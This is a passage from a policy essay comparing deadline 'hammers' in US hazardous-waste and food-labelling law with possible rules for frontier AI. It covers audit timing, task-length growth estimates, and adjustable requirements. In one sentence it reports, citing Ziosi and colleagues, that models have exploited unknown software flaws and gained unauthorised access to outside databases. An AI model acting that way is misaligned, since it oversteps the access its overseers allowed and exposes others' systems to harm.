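Legislators can also write a fallback rule, which lawyers call a "hammer", that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which became law on 8 November 1984, contain a well-known example. Congress doubted that landfills could contain hazardous waste permanently, so it set dates after which nobody could put untreated waste in or on the ground unless they could show that it would not leak for as long as it remained hazardous. EPA had to set treatment standards, and waste that met them could still go to landfill.

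EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) explains that the law attached different consequences to different deadlines, so readers can compare how the agency responded to each.

| Wastes | EPA's deadline | If EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on most land disposal | Issued standards on 7 November |
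| Certain cyanides, metals, acids and other chemicals | 8 July 1987 | Ban on most land disposal | Issued standards for some on 8 July |
| First third of the rest | 8 August 1988 | Limits on landfills and ponds | Issued standards for some on 8 August |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Limits on landfills and ponds | Issued standards for some in June |
| Final third | 8 May 1990 | Ban on all land disposal | Issued standards on 8 May |
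| Wastes listed after the law passed | Six months after listing | Nothing automatic | Missed the deadline for some |

The deadlines backed by a full ban worked well. For the cyanides and metals, Congress had written concentration limits into the law, so the ban applied even without an EPA standard. Under the milder fallback, companies could keep using modern landfills if they certified that they had no practical alternative, and EPA left many of those wastes for later. *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (Oil & Gas Journal, March 1990) reported that EPA had set standards for 121 wastes since 1986 and had more than 415 left to cover by 8 May.

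Without the threat of an automatic ban, EPA missed its deadline for some newly listed wastes and acted only after the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase II* (1994). The comparison is imperfect because EPA had only six months for each of those wastes, but five and a half years for the final third.

The full ban also changed what companies wanted. A firm that produces waste normally saves money while there is no standard. But after May 1990, it would have had nowhere on land to put waste that lacked a standard, so it needed EPA to finish the standards. EPA (1990) expected the last rule to cost industry $350 million to $440 million a year.

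The rush weakened that last rule. EPA's proposal had discouraged companies from diluting waste until it no longer counted as hazardous, because the toxic chemicals would still be there. The final version allowed dilution for most waste that was hazardous because it could ignite, corrode or react violently. Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, blames the shortage of time and the pressure of the fallback for the change. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned parts of the rule, and EPA had to add treatment requirements for some wastes.

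Under a similar fallback in a 1990 food-labelling law, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules would have become final if the agency took longer than 24 months to finalize them. The agency habitually missed deadlines but largely met this one. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that it neglected other duties to do so and arguably left too little time for some scientific questions.

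The waste law also allowed for genuine obstacles. The U.S. Code's *Standards applicable to owners and operators of hazardous waste treatment* lets EPA delay a ban for up to two years if the country lacks the capacity to treat a particular waste. A company can get a further extension of up to a year if it has a binding contract to provide that capacity but cannot finish in time for reasons beyond its control. EPA gave the industry until May 1992 for some of the final third. Companies got more time where they needed it, while the ban took effect for everything else.

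### Would a fallback work for AI?

A fallback like the food-labelling one might have saved the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule, because the proposal would have become binding when the department failed to finish it. The new administration could have tried to withdraw the proposal first, but it would have had to do so openly instead of letting it lapse.

An outright ban on releasing new models until an agency set testing standards would put more pressure on everyone, and legislators would probably be tempted to lift it. An automatic rule binds the agency, but legislators can change it, as EU legislators did when they moved the start date of the high-risk duties, which had been due to start whether or not the technical standards were ready.

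The waste law's extensions may therefore be the most useful part to copy. An AI law could give a developer up to a year more for its first audit if it had signed a contract with an auditor who could not start in time. The contract would show that the developer had tried to comply, and auditors could hire staff knowing they had paying customers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go without one.

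The hard part is deciding what the fallback should require. Wu notes that Congress usually leaves a rule's content to an agency because Congress cannot easily specify it. For frontier AI, legislators could point to an existing text, such as the safety chapter of the EU's Code, which several leading American developers have signed.

### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

AI rules should be faster to carry out than most older rules, for several reasons. The state laws put their heaviest duties on a few large developers, whereas OSHA had to show that dozens of different industries could afford its silica limit. A developer can change its software or testing procedure without rebuilding a factory. It also doesn't have to wait for its competitors' equipment, as the railways did with train control.

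Developers already run many of the tests that legislators want. Partly for this reason, California's law could take effect about three months after the governor signed it. But a rule that mostly requires what companies already do will improve safety less than one that requires more. NHTSA had the same problem when it estimated how many lives its camera rule would save, because carmakers were already installing cameras.

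Some AI developers have asked for regulation, which reactor owners and carmakers seldom did. But a company can support a law in general and still seek weak terms, as carmakers did with cameras. Safety advocates made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill.

Other differences are likely to slow AI rules down. Besides the lack of a licence, there are few independent evaluators, and experts disagree about what their tests should measure. AI evaluations are even harder to standardise than the crash-test dummies that delayed automatic car restraints, because a model's score can depend on its tools, the wording of its instructions and how long it can work on a task.

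Competition is the other obstacle. A reactor owner that shuts down for a week to install a vent loses a week's revenue, but an AI developer that pauses may fall behind permanently. Governments worry about rival states in the same way, as President Trump did about China. Competition can also make a common rule more attractive, since a company loses less by testing carefully if its rivals have to do the same. But the rule helps only if it covers all the important rivals, including those abroad.

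The fast cases also mostly followed disasters. The NRC's order came after Fukushima, the cockpit doors after the September 11 hijackings, and TSA's pipeline directives after the Colonial attack. Disasters speed up the decision to act more reliably than they speed up the work, as the slow installation of train control showed. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan for AI because some harms, such as the theft of model weights, are irreversible.

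### How far AI could advance before the first audits

Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028, about 18 months later. One way to judge that wait is by how quickly AI models become able to do longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every seven months. Its January 2026 figures implied a doubling time of about three months for the period since 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated around four months.

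At four months,

18 months ÷ 4 months = 4.5 doublings

2^4.5 ≈ 23

If a model could do 16 hours of human work in July 2026, its successors could do about nine 40-hour weeks of it by January 2028. The increase over those 18 months would be 64-fold if the doubling time were three months, but only about sixfold if it were seven. The trend may not continue, and METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure models beyond 16 hours.

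By the same arithmetic, if an agency had to write a rule first and finished 386 days late, the average in Gersen and O'Connell's study, the delay would add about 3.2 doublings, or a further ninefold rise.

Task length doesn't measure risk, however. A model might spend weeks building harmless accounting software, while a short answer could help someone make a biological weapon. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear ways to check success, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for many real uses. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well others can defend themselves. Risk could rise much less than 23-fold, or jump suddenly when a model learns to do one dangerous thing.

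The wait does not make Illinois' law obsolete either, because the auditor will check whatever safety framework the developer has at the time. But developers will probably release several generations of models before the first audit.

### The evidence dilemma

Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments regulating a technology that changes this fast. Acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

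OSHA made both mistakes. It first adopted hundreds of industry standards and rarely updated them, and later it took until 2016 to tighten its silica limit.

The dilemma is less severe if a government can collect evidence without waiting. Ziosi and colleagues see this as the purpose of California's disclosure law, but don't consider the law sufficient. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research, which could make progress much faster still.

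Disclosure provides limited evidence, because developers know more than officials and choose much of what to test. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents weaken the argument for waiting until the risks are more than hypothetical, though they do not settle which rules would work best.

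### Requirements that can change

Another response to the dilemma is to write rules that officials can adjust. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law. TSA has revised its pipeline directives several times since 2021. Some developers' voluntary frameworks have requirements that tighten only if a model becomes more dangerous, so they adjust without revision.

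Adjustable rules give lobbyists more chances to weaken them, because each review reopens the argument and companies will be better represented than the public. Firms also find it harder to prepare for a requirement that may change, which is why the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates for high-risk systems. And if a safeguard depends on a model's abilities, regulators and developers need to agree on how to test them, or a developer can dispute the result instead of adding the safeguard.

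A legislature could let officials strengthen a rule but not weaken it. Opponents of MSHA's new silica proposal say the federal mine-safety law already works this way. But such a clause can also protect a badly designed rule. A narrower version would write into law the duty to have an outside evaluation and the date that duty begins, and let officials update only the tests. Developers could still dispute the tests, but they would have to be evaluated under the existing ones until the dispute ended.
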